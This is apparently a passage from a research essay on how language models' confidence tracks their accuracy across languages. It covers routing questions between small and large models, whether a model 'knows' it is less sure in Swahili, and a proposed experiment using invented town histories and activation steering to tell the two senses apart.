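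Ranking all the questions together also sent a higher share of questions to the larger model in some languages than in others. The gap was widest for Qwen3 on reading comprehension, where it reached 30 points. On average, the system sent 44% of English questions to the larger model and 51% to 53% of questions in the other three languages. Compared with sending half of the questions in each language, this lowered accuracy by 1.35 points in English and raised it by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the others.

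Hossen and colleagues conclude that English is the most clearly disadvantaged language, but its accuracy was still 61%, compared with 48% to 52% in the other languages. If confidence falls with accuracy, a good system should send on more questions from the weaker languages, so an unequal split can be a sign that it is working. It is more worrying when another language got the least help, as Bangla did in three of the nine combinations of model family and task, and Urdu did in one. Users in those cases would be worse off if the small model was more confident than its accuracy justified.

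Equal shares caused little loss of accuracy overall. In seven of the nine combinations, accuracy averaged over the four languages was statistically indistinguishable from that of the single ranking.

### Two meanings of "know"

In one sense, a model knows that it is less sure in Swahili if its confidence is reliably linked to whether its Swahili answers are correct. In a stricter sense, it must also have some internal information about how good it is at Swahili compared with English.

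The best case for the looser sense of "know" starts from how people use the word. We say that someone speaking a second language knows when she is unsure if she makes most of her mistakes on the words she hesitates over, even though she may be unable to predict her exam score or explain her hesitation. Users also need a reliable link between a model's uncertainty and its errors to decide which answers to check, and researchers can measure that link without agreeing on what counts as a representation. The link may be a by-product of training on log loss, but that doesn't matter, because people don't choose how they acquire their feelings of doubt either. By this standard, there is a good case that GPT-6 Luna knows when it is unsure about Swahili requests, and a weak case that LLaMA3 knows when it is unsure about Swahili exam questions.

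Something can respond reliably to a condition without knowing about it. A thermometer's reading falls with the temperature, but nobody would say that the thermometer knows it is cold. Similarly, a model's confidence might fall in Swahili only because the question contains rare tokens. That cue works as long as unfamiliar wording coincides with missing knowledge, but it fails when a question uses common Swahili words to ask for a fact the model never learned.

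A further argument for the stricter sense is that "I am less sure in Swahili than in English" compares two languages, whereas confidence in a single answer involves no comparison. A person who knows this about herself can use it in new situations, for example by asking to take an exam in English or by warning a reader before starting a translation. Confidence that changes when someone rewords a question also looks more like a reaction to wording than stable information about competence.

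The existing experiments don't settle which sense applies. The French-trained probe shows that models have internal features linked to correctness in several languages, but those features might represent how hard a question is rather than how capable the model is. Models also give better estimates after reasoning in English, which shows that more information is available than their usual output contains, but doesn't show what that information is about.

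### An experiment to separate the two

A useful experiment would change what a model knows in each language while keeping the test questions the same. Researchers could invent histories for two towns, X and Y, and train two copies of one model on them. The first copy would learn the facts about X in Swahili and the facts about Y in English, and the second would learn the reverse. Both copies should also be trained on the same amount of other text about both towns in both languages, so that neither can infer which language it learned a town's facts in just from how often the town's name appeared in each.

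The test then has three parts:

1. Ask both copies about every fact in both languages, to check that each is more accurate in the language in which it learned the fact. If the facts carry over fully between languages, the experiment won't work.
2. Record the confidence in each answer.
3. In a new conversation, before showing any questions, name a town and ask the copy to predict its score in each language and to choose the language of the test.

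Both copies get identical prompts, so the wording can't explain a difference between them. If both copies always chose English, even though confidence reliably followed accuracy in each, they would lack usable information about their own competence. They might choose English only because their training data suggests that language models do better in English.

If each copy chose the language in which it had learned the facts, that would be much better evidence for the stricter sense. Given the same prompt about town X, the first copy would have to choose Swahili, against the general rule, and the second would have to choose English.

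A defender of the looser sense could reply that the model judges its competence in each language by recalling a few facts and using its confidence in them. That is possible, and people may judge their own abilities in much the same way. If so, a representation of competence might just be a new use of the reliable link between confidence and accuracy, and the two senses would be closer than they first appear.

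Researchers could also test whether the model uses the signal that Kyriakou and colleagues' probe detects. They would shift the model's activations in the direction the probe associates with wrong answers, without changing the question, and check whether the stated confidence falls and the choice of language changes. As a control, they would shift the activations by the same amount in a random direction. If only the probe's direction had an effect, the model would be using the signal. If neither direction did, the signal might be available only to someone reading the activations from outside.
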